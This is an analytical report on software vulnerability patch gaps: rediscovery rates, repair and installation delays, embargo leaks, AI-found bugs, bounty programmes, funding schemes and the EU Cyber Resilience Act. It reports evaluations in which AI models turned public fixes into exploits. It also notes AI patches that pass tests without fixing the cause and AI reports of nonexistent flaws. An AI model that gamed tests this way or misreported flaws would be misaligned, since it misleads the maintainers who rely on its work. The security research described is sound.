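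The same numbers matter for governments that keep zero-days for spying. In the United States, agencies decide whether to keep or report a vulnerability through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Ablon and Bogart's low rates support keeping vulnerabilities secret, since one that others are unlikely to find exposes the public to little extra risk. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and vulnerabilities last long enough, a process run in good faith would seldom choose to report them.

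The higher rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues found support reporting vulnerabilities rather than keeping them secret. The first version of their paper also suggested that the rediscovery of vulnerabilities kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but they removed that estimate in the revision. A leak of tools from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, provides a small check on the rediscovery rate. Somebody else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20% rate because nobody outside the agency knows how large its whole collection was.

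A low rate for each vulnerability can still mean regular losses from a large collection. An agency that holds 50 should expect about three a year to become public at 5.7%, and six or seven at 13%. Even at the lower rate, the chance that all 50 stay secret for a year is only 5%. Ablon and Bogart advise those on the attacking side to keep only a few vulnerabilities for each piece of software. A government that did so and reported the rest would still have a way in, and the public would be exposed to fewer vulnerabilities.

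These estimates come from a period when people and fuzzers did the searching. The flaws that lasted longest in the secret collection had gone unnoticed by others for years, and people now report old, severe flaws several times as often as in 2025. If that continues, vulnerabilities in secret collections will not last as long as they did between 2002 and 2016, so they will be riskier to keep and less valuable to the agencies that keep them.

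## How long users stay exposed after a vulnerability is found

Most of the earlier examples assumed a response time (L) of 30 days, which was probably generous to defenders. Few if any studies follow the same vulnerabilities from a private report to the last unpatched machine, so an estimate of L has to combine separate figures for each stage:

| Stage | Recent figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
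| Triage | 28 days before an acknowledgement | One report of a critical flaw in PHP, 2026 |
| Report to release | Median of 96 to 119 days, depending on the year | Reports that one bounty programme passed to vendors |
| Report to release | Median of 36 to 45 days | Outsiders' reports to Chrome, 2026 |
| Carrying the fix into other versions | More than 28 days | Some Linux distributions, one flaw, 2026 |
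| Installation | Median of 43 days | Vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, 2025 |

These medians come from different groups, so they can't strictly be added, but together they suggest an L of about five months for a company that uses ordinary commercial software.

### Triage and writing the fix

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On 24 August 2026 the security firm Wiz reported flaws in PHP that let a stranger run commands on a server. According to Wiz's timeline, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the PHP team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October.

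The team had known about the underlying problem for much longer. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces it to an audit in 2024. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed that if PHP ran out of its allowed memory at the wrong moment, it could leave half-finished data behind and later treat that data as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix had a drawback, since one might break existing programs, another might make servers easier to crash, and another required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team needed consensus to choose a fix and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

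On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same cause, and Calif's report included a way to exploit it. The Foundation describes the two reports as independent, although Calif was working within a programme run by OpenAI. The Foundation then made the repair its top priority, and the work took 71 days. L was about two years, measured from the first signs in 2024.

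PHP's fix was unusually hard to design. Sistany argues that writing the patch is usually a small part of the job, and that most of the cost lies in checking that it breaks nothing else, adapting it to older versions, scheduling a release and waiting for customers to upgrade. Sistany adds that no one has published a breakdown of these costs that could test the claim.

Paperwork also adds to the delay. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reference numbers for vulnerabilities used to take two or three days to arrive and now take three to four weeks. He publishes repaired versions without waiting for the number, but many companies track vulnerabilities by number, so they may overlook these releases.

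### Reports that wait and reports that nobody fixes

The longest record of repair times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports and gives vendors 120 days to act on them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its cases and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest figure, from six weeks with only 28 fixed cases, was 148 days. The medians are close to the deadline, so many vendors probably plan around it. If they do, a shorter deadline would bring faster repairs.

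Chrome is quicker, and its median time for outsiders' reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 44 in 2025 and 36–45 in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, though they may have involved easier flaws or included clearer demonstrations.

These medians cover only the reports that somebody fixed. Lbath and colleagues also counted how many reports led to a fix at all:

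| How the report reached the project | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, built into the project's own testing, within 90 days (2021) | 23,907 | 71% |
| Google's Big Sleep, a small number of checked reports | 87 | 94% |
| Anthropic, reports first reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

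A group has no median response time until at least half of its reports have led to a fix. A median for only the quarter of reports that were fixed would be much shorter than most users' wait. The programmes' reports also differ in age, severity and accuracy, so the table doesn't show that a different delivery method would have raised the 5%. Some of the large batches are recent, and more fixes may follow.

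### Patches written by AI

If maintainers can't keep up, an AI model could write the patches. Researchers at Off-by-1 Labs, part of the password-manager company 1Password, tested this on six vulnerabilities, and about half of the patches did not work. Keith Hoodlet, who runs the lab, described the design to Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. All six flaws were severe, and the researchers chose ones less than two months old when work began in May 2026 because a model may have seen the official fix for an older flaw during training. Six cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate for other kinds of flaw.

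Researchers who test repair systems often count a patch as plausible if it stops the original demonstration of the flaw and passes the project's existing tests. Sistany cites systems that score above 80% by this measure on standard collections of flaws in C and C++ programs. A plausible patch can be wrong, however. In the Picload case, the defender's demonstration file had 5,000 colours, and ordinary files never have more than 256. A patch that rejects any file with more than 4,000 colours would stop the demonstration and pass every test, but an attacker could still use a file with 3,000.

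An incorrect patch that passes review can be worse than a delayed one, because the announcement shows attackers where to look while users who have installed the update believe they are safe. People also write incomplete fixes.

Results are better where people check the patches before submitting them. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme and all the patches that an AI agent had adapted from newer Linux kernels to older ones. AI may be better at adapting patches than writing new ones, because a correct fix already exists for comparison.

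### Fixes that miss the released version

Developers on most projects write new code in a main branch and publish numbered versions from it. A fix in the main branch protects users only when somebody also copies it into the versions they run, which is called backporting. PHP's maintainers, for example, had to release four repaired versions on the same day.

Sometimes nobody copies the fix into the released version. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched open-source projects for security fixes that were in the main branch but missing from the latest release, and told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that there were thousands. The maintainers generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The public record of the change often named the security advisory, which is how Nisimi found the most serious cases and how an attacker could find them.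 Nisimi blames manual work: only the maintainer knows which versions still need support, small teams concentrate on new features, and some projects that have set up a label to trigger the copying never use it. Nisimi didn't say how many of the missing fixes leave a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, but where they do, the patch gap has no set end date.

Products that depend on the library must then update it. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automatically proposed security updates to their libraries, and 3% of the updates broke the build. Most projects still kept some outdated libraries.

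### Installing the fix

Verizon's annual report on data breaches has the largest set of figures on how organisations install fixes. It covers CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which companies had good reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany adds that the share with no fixes installed rose from 12% to 16%. The remaining 58% or so were fixed on some machines but not others.

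*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. In them, administrators closed findings as quickly as before, in a median of nine days, but the number of machines needing one of these fixes rose by 78%, from 295.8 million instances to 527.3 million. The nine-day median is lower than the 43-day figure because it counts only the findings that somebody closed, and because a company that fixes most of its servers in a week may take months to reach the last one.

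Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, when exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years. These incidents came before the 2026 surge in vulnerabilities found with AI, so next year's backlog may well be larger.

### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, measures the time from a patch to the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the negative figure means that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

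An average can't establish that, because a few long-running zero-days would be enough to produce Mandiant's result. If attackers use three vulnerabilities 60 days before the patch and seven others ten days after it, the average is −11 days, even though they use most of the vulnerabilities after the patch.

Lbath and colleagues used medians and found no acceleration in exploitation. Among vulnerabilities that reached CISA's list within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24% and 30% were on the list by the day of publication, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after publication in 2026, slightly later than in previous years. CISA adds a vulnerability only when it has reliable evidence of exploitation, so the first attacks come earlier than the listing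 dates.

By some counts, attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities. Rapid7, a security company, found that attackers exploited 146 newly published severe vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71. Whether or not the number is rising, attackers usually exploit the vulnerabilities they target within days, while the median organisation takes six weeks to finish patching.

### The patch gap in open source

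As with Picload, an open-source project's fix is usually public before users can install it, whereas a closed-source company can keep its fix private until release. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes before releasing the version that contains them, and describes them as ordinary improvements.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether GLM 5.3, an AI model that anybody can download, could use this interval. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model in August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model received the browser, some simple tools and everything that was public on the release day. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who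 opened it. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the model was told at the start to look for fixes not yet released and then worked without help.

It succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work. Setup and testing brought the total cost to more than $100,000, but an attacker would have to do that preparation only once.

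The six successes aren't independent. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues show that the skill needed to turn some fixes into attacks is no longer scarce, but they make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain overall.

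Users of closed software are also exposed between a patch's release and its installation. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview on published patches. Digital Today reports that the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and others for Windows at about $2,000 each. A test by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, suggests that closed code still gives some protection. Leading models made much smaller gains on compiled code than on source code, according to VPN Central's *AI-powered exploitation could erase the patch window defenders rely on*.

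### Embargoes that leak

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that a hint may now be as useful to attackers as a patch. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy's website received attempts to exploit one type of flaw within about ten minutes of a fix for it in an OCaml project going out for discussion. Releasing a fix within a week or two had previously seemed reasonable. Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the conclusion that open-source projects need to change how they respond to security problems.

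The ten-minute timing is weaker evidence than the experiment. Automated scanners try common attacks on public websites all day, so it could be a coincidence, but the agents' success doesn't depend on the timing.

PHP's embargo on two critical flaws failed in October, when their reference numbers began to circulate online on the 20th, two days before the planned release. The project published its patches the next day. The Foundation blamed the leak on Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, according to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. But Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports. That was before the leak, so somebody had found the flaws independently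 or heard about them earlier. Two days after the patches came out, another critical PHP flaw became public with no patch. PHP was still preparing the update on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

Some coordinators have begun to give up on secrecy. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who handles vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, was tempted to stop keeping reports of AI-found vulnerabilities private, on the assumption that others can easily find them too. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat bugs found with AI as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

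Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, argues that people were breaking embargoes long before AI, but also explains why embargoes exist. If two vendors have the same flaw in their products and one publishes its fix first, attackers can use that fix to attack the other's customers.

How long an embargo should last depends on how easily attackers could find the flaw. If they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it each day, they have a 9% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo, and the time to prepare is probably worth that risk. At one in forty per day, the chance rises to about 90%, and secrecy mostly keeps users, rather than attackers, from learning about the flaw.

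### Log4Shell and Copy Fail

Log4Shell was a 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. If an attacker could get a program to log a specially written message, for example by typing it into a chat box, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Copy Fail, made public in April 2026, let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. The days in the table are counted from the private report.

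| Step | Log4Shell | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake introduced | 2013 | 2017 |
| Private report | 24 November 2021 | 23 March 2026 |
| Repair in the public code | Before day 15 | Day 9 |
| First known attack | Day 7 | Soon after the announcement |
| Public announcement | Day 15 | Day 37 |
| Working exploit in public | Day 15 | By day 38 |
| Fixed version | Day 16 | Some major distributions still had none on day 37 |

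Log4j's maintainers took just over two weeks to release a fix for Log4Shell, and by then attackers were already trying to exploit it. Cloudflare later found an attempt from 1 December. The first fix was incomplete, so the maintainers issued a second on 13 December and more later that month. Many companies had to find out that their products contained Log4j before they could apply the fixes. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

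The Linux kernel developers fixed Copy Fail faster, but most people get Linux from a distribution, such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, which must add the fix to the versions it supports. The fix had been public for 28 days when the flaw was announced, according to the dates in Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, and some major distributions still hadn't shipped it. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that a reliable exploit appeared within 24 hours. American officials soon said that attackers were using it, according to Blogshop's *US Sounds Alarm Over “CopyFail” Bug Hitting Core Linux Systems*.

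As a stopgap for Copy Fail, administrators could switch off the part of the kernel that contained it, as Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* advises. That ends the exposure at once, and many users would not notice the feature was gone.

### Shortening the wait

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix enters the public code at a random moment and goes into the next weekly release, attackers can see it for an average of 3.5 days before users can install it. About five in seven fixes would be visible for more than 48 hours, the time limit in Epoch AI's experiment. With daily releases, the average would be 12 hours, which is how long the model's fastest attempt took. Ament and colleagues therefore also suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would remove this part of the patch gap, but it would also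 remove the outside review that makes open code attractive.

Automatic updates shorten the last stage. One study cited by Lbath and colleagues followed 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half of those with silent updates had the patch within 27 days, while it took 41 days for half of those whose users had to act.

The usual objection to patching quickly is that a hasty patch can do more damage than an attack. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. PHP's team delayed its fix partly because it feared this kind of harm. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has also argued that patching faster will only help organisations to a limited extent, according to Risky Business.

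Whether to wait before installing an update depends on how likely attackers are to use the vulnerability it fixes. Suppose an update has a 3% chance of breaking the print shop's website, which would cost $2,000 to repair. Installing it immediately costs $60 on average, and the shop might avoid that cost by waiting a month while others discover any faults. But a successful attack would cost $50,000, and if attackers use the flaw, the shop has a one-in-ten chance of being hit that month. If attackers use only one vulnerability in a hundred, waiting costs $50 on average, slightly less than installing the update immediately. Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, waiting costs $5,000 on average. Companies can reasonably test routine updates first, but they should immediately install updates that fix the vulnerabilities in Verizon's figures.

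Sending an update to a small share of machines first catches many faults within hours and delays the rest only slightly.

### Leaving fewer vulnerabilities to fix

Other remedies reduce how often L matters without changing L itself. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. In such a language, a Picload file with too many colours would produce an error message instead of an opening for attackers. Google has written much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and the proportion of Android's vulnerabilities that involve memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. This remedy has the strongest evidence of the 15 that Lbath and colleagues graded, but the benefit so far comes from new code, and translating old programs remains difficult. Memory safety also would not have stopped Log4Shell, because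 Java is already memory-safe.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program can't behave in a specified bad way for any input the proof covers. One vendor reports that AI models helped prove that 239 functions in 123 libraries can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. A proof doesn't cover dangers that nobody specified, and Lbath and colleagues note that verified systems have mostly failed where they meet unverified code.

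Projects can also remove code that few people use. Tailoring a Linux kernel to one purpose has removed 50% to 85% of the code an attacker could reach. Dividing a program into isolated compartments limits the damage from flaws in the code that remains. After Chrome began to run each website in its own process, reports of flaws that let one site read another's data fell from nine to two in six months.

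## Does paying for testing and repair work?

In Varian's model, users check shared code too little because each pays the full cost of a check but gets only a small part of the benefit. A bounty gives strangers a private reward for finding a vulnerability. Pooled funding buys checks and repairs that no single user would pay for, and a law can make a company liable for its customers' losses. Bounties and grants have existed for years, but the people who run them have mostly counted reports, fixes and projects helped, and have seldom measured whether fewer users were harmed.

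### Why bounty programmes need newcomers

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other organisations. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses the date and size of each reward to study 35 public HackerOne programmes from December 2013 to February 2016.

For any one researcher, the expected payoff from a single programme falls quickly. The chance of reaching a kth find in the same programme fell roughly as k^−1.85, while total earnings by that point rose as k^1.40. A tenth find is therefore about 1.4% as likely as a first, and a researcher who makes one has earned about 25 times as much in total, so the expected payoff is only about 35% of what it was at the start. When finds are counted across all programmes, a tenth is 9% as likely as a first and total earnings are 17 times as high, so the expected payoff rises by about half. Researchers do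 better by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one, even before accounting for the effort of searching.

Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each person has particular skills and habits, which can find only some flaws and are hard to change. Anderson, Brady and Ball had predicted this in early work. Their explanation also accounts for why programmes did better than their individual members. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds, whereas each time Böhme and Falk doubled their fuzzing machines, they found only about the same number of additional bugs. Some of that difference may arise because programmes with easy flaws or high rewards attract more people in the first place.

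Discoveries still slowed as programmes aged, falling to about 40% of the earlier rate when a programme had been running ten times as long. Each new programme that opened in a given month was also associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing one. So some of the attention a bounty attracts would otherwise have gone to other programmes. Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to keep recruiting people who have never searched the product, and to publicise major updates, which give everyone new code to search.

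### What happened to curl's bounty

The curl project offered rewards for reporting vulnerabilities from 2019 until January 2026. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, about $1,150 each, which was cheap for a program with billions of installations. Then generative AI made plausible reports very easy to write. In 2025 about 20% of the reports to curl were "AI slop", confident accounts of flaws that didn't exist, and only 5% were genuine, according to HeroDevs, a company that supports old open-source software.

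Reading the reports cost far more than the rewards did. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, says each report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours. If only one in 20 is genuine, a project spends 40 to 160 hours for each real vulnerability, though maintainers can probably dismiss obvious nonsense faster.

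curl stopped paying at the end of January, and about a month later Stenberg wrote that the flood had largely dried up. The project had also moved its reporting form to another site during that month, so the money may not explain the whole drop.

The reports soon came back, and this time they were good. In late May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. The curl project paid nothing for them. AI had made searching so easy that credit, curiosity or the wish to show off a tool was enough to motivate people.

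Most of the reports still didn't describe vulnerabilities:

| Reports to curl in 2026 | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week in April | 7 | 1 |
| A scan with Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| A week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 |
| Another AI scan | 45 | 5 |

The rest were mostly real mistakes that an attacker couldn't use. Of the 45 findings in the last scan, Stenberg counted 36 as ordinary bugs and one as completely wrong. Such reports take longer to judge than slop, because the maintainer has to understand the code before deciding that the flaw is harmless. Stenberg told a technical meeting in October that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

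By early May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in 28 years. By mid-October it had published another 49, about a quarter as many, bringing the total to 237. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, one report a day takes a small team 14 to 56 hours a week, on top of maintaining the program.

In July the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports and took a rest. Companies with paid support contracts kept their service, so a worried company could have bought one. Stenberg reports that none did, and concludes that commercial users weren't worried. Free riding doesn't fully explain this, because a support contract protects the company that buys it. The one-month pause may have been too short for companies to approve a purchase. But Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years and has never sponsored the project or bought support.

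Since 26 October, people who find a flaw of low or medium severity have had to report it in curl's public issue tracker. Over 90% of recent submissions would have fallen under this rule. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes, and accepts that attackers will also see these flaws, sometimes weeks before a release. curl has lengthened its patch gap because it has too few people to handle these reports in private.

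### Rules that keep people out

Other projects and bounty platforms kept offering rewards but tightened their rules. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The Node.js project refuses reports from anyone without a track record. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, use a game-theoretic model to examine whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports.

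In the game, a company posts a reward for severe vulnerabilities. Researchers compete for the same prizes, so they join until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part. They then race a fixed number of attackers to find each vulnerability. The company pays for the damage attackers do, the rewards, and triage (checking reports), which costs β per unit of the researchers' total effort.

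A stricter rule discourages researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In the main example, which has ten attackers, it cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage is free (β = 0), the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3, in the model's units, because attackers win more races. If β is 0.8, the cost falls from 20.5 to 17.2. The rule lowers the total cost when β is above about 0.21, and this threshold is higher for companies that would lose more from an attack. In the main example, a company that adjusts its reward gains nothing from the rule, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less.

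The platform might not notice that the company is getting less protection, because the platform's statistics improve. With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a given vulnerability rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

However, the model leaves out the main reason for the rules, which is to remove worthless reports, because all its reports come from honest searching. Its attackers also win most races, which is hard to reconcile with how few published vulnerabilities are exploited. When Oyama and colleagues set the attackers' share of wins between 5% and 50%, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so rules were worthwhile more often.

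They also offer a test that doesn't depend on these numbers. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saves exceeds the cost of an attack times the drop in valid severe reports. For example, a rule that saves a company $60,000 but reduces such reports by three has helped if an attack costs less than $20,000. In an open-source project, the savings and the losses go to different people. curl's maintainers do the triage and its users suffer the attacks, so maintainers who look after their own time may cut reports further than users would like. Rules against newcomers are especially risky if Maillart and colleagues are right that new people make most of the new finds.

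### Grants, staff and coalitions

Direct funding lets many users share a cost that none of them would pay alone. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by companies, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative within three weeks of Heartbleed. Thirteen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and OpenSSL got money for two full-time developers and an audit. The computer scientist James Walden later studied OpenSSL's records and found that by the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before Heartbleed, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL new volunteers and scrutiny, so we can't credit the money with all of the improvement.

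Later schemes follow the same pattern:

| Scheme | Money | What it paid for or produced |
|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, 2014 | $3.9 million pledged over three years | Two OpenSSL developers, an audit, and help for other projects |
| Alpha-Omega, 2022 | $5 million at the start, from Microsoft and Google | Security staff for big projects and automated scans of small ones |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, Germany, 2022 | More than €23 million by late 2024 | Maintenance work on about 60 projects |
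| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, 2024 | $10,000 per project | Training and support for 188 projects |
| Lightwell, 2026 | $5 billion | Work on vulnerable packages that Red Hat's business customers use |

Few of these schemes have published results that can be compared with their cost. One exception is a scan that Alpha-Omega funded in 2023. Hafiz and Ahamed, of the security company OpenRefactory, examined findings from 1,079 projects and sent 168 reports, often with a fix attached. Maintainers accepted about 45% of the reports. Plushcap's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* reports that 92% of the latest group of projects in the GitHub fund had switched on key security features. But switching on a scanner is an early step, and projects that apply for security training may be more careful than others to begin with. A better test would admit eligible applicants at random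 and compare their repair times with those of the remaining applicants a year later.

The Sovereign Tech Agency is unusual because taxpayers finance it. It began as the Sovereign Tech Fund, with money from Germany's economics ministry. It commissions maintenance that companies seldom sponsor, such as updating old code and improving tests. A government can solve the free-rider problem within its borders by taxing everyone a little, although users in other countries still benefit without paying.

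Funding is uneven across projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, the home of Log4j, took in $2.4 million. Projects also find it easier to raise money after a disaster than for the careful work that prevents one. Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects that once shipped a horrible bug and could then hire several engineers.

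Five industry coalitions started in the spring and summer of 2026, as Poireault (2026) describes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. They include Lightwell (from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat), Athena (from the security company Chainguard) and Akrites (from the Linux Foundation). Chainguard's security chief says banks had asked for help because AI models were finding vulnerabilities that the banks weren't equipped to fix. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to receive vulnerability reports and speed up repairs.

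Maintainers need help handling security reports. OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to about 70. If each took two to eight hours, that would be 140 to 560 hours of work a month, enough to occupy the two developers from 2014 before they wrote any code. The coalitions help every user only if their repairs reach the original projects. If a company fixes an old version of Picload only for its own customers, it has sold them a private good, and everyone else still has the flaw.

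### Reports that arrive with a fix

Funders can also pay people to check flaws and prepare fixes before the maintainer hears about them. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a fix. The checking took about two days per project.

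By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 5% for the reports that Anthropic sent directly. But the six projects already had GitHub's support, so they are not a typical sample. Only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so the other 41 may still have been in the patch gap.

Checking is cheap if one person can do it in two days per project. A thousand projects would then take about nine working years, or $1.8 million at $200,000 a year. But the remaining work falls on maintainers, whose time is harder to buy. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

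Results from Patch the Planet, OpenAI's repair programme with Trail of Bits, support this. Only about a quarter of its reports have led to a fix, but most described real bugs. At one point, maintainers had confirmed 1,357 of the 2,036 bugs Trail of Bits had reported. Some teams fix bugs very quickly. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

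Pesoli proposes judging search campaigns partly by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. In one campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If each report had taken a maintainer two hours, that would be 22 fixes for 224 hours, or about 0.1 an hour. The GitHub pilot's 55 fixes for 198 hours would be almost 0.3 an hour. The comparison is rough, since some of the other 90 Firefox reports may have led to ordinary bug fixes. But weak reports lower a campaign's score on this measure, whereas they would raise a count of findings.

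The measure favors easy fixes unless someone weights fixes by severity, and it leaves out the time people spend preparing the reports. In an example from Contrast Security that Stenberg quotes, an AI scan of a company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000. Maintainers in the GitHub pilot did not bear such a cost because Microsoft and GitHub paid for the checking.

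AI can't yet take over the rest of the job. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that about half of the AI patches they tested failed. Models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. A maintainer who receives a patch still has to understand the flaw. CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software, therefore asks companies in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) to give expert employees time to work on open source, as well as to pay for scans and triage.

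### What maintainers report

In 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers, mostly about proposed code changes rather than vulnerability reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they receive are low-quality or AI-generated. The estimate for all projects was about a quarter. These figures are impressions, and the question groups low-quality code with good code written by AI.

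The larger projects reported the most slop, the fastest growth and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers named burnout as their main worry. Extra contributors submit more changes to review, but usually only a few trusted people can approve them. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet changes. Respondents said AI cut their reviewing time by over 40%, but about one in five developers said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

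Some of the problem predates AI. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), based on 80 survey responses and 22 interviews, found that some maintainers ignored vulnerability reports entirely, even when their projects had had vulnerabilities before. Paying for more vulnerability searches would not help the users of those projects.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Grants are voluntary, and Stenberg points out that no law forces an open-source project to fix its flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, puts duties on the companies that sell products containing the code. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

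The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of the software components inside them, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must choose open-source components carefully. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written, so a company couldn't legally repair Picload only for its own customers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

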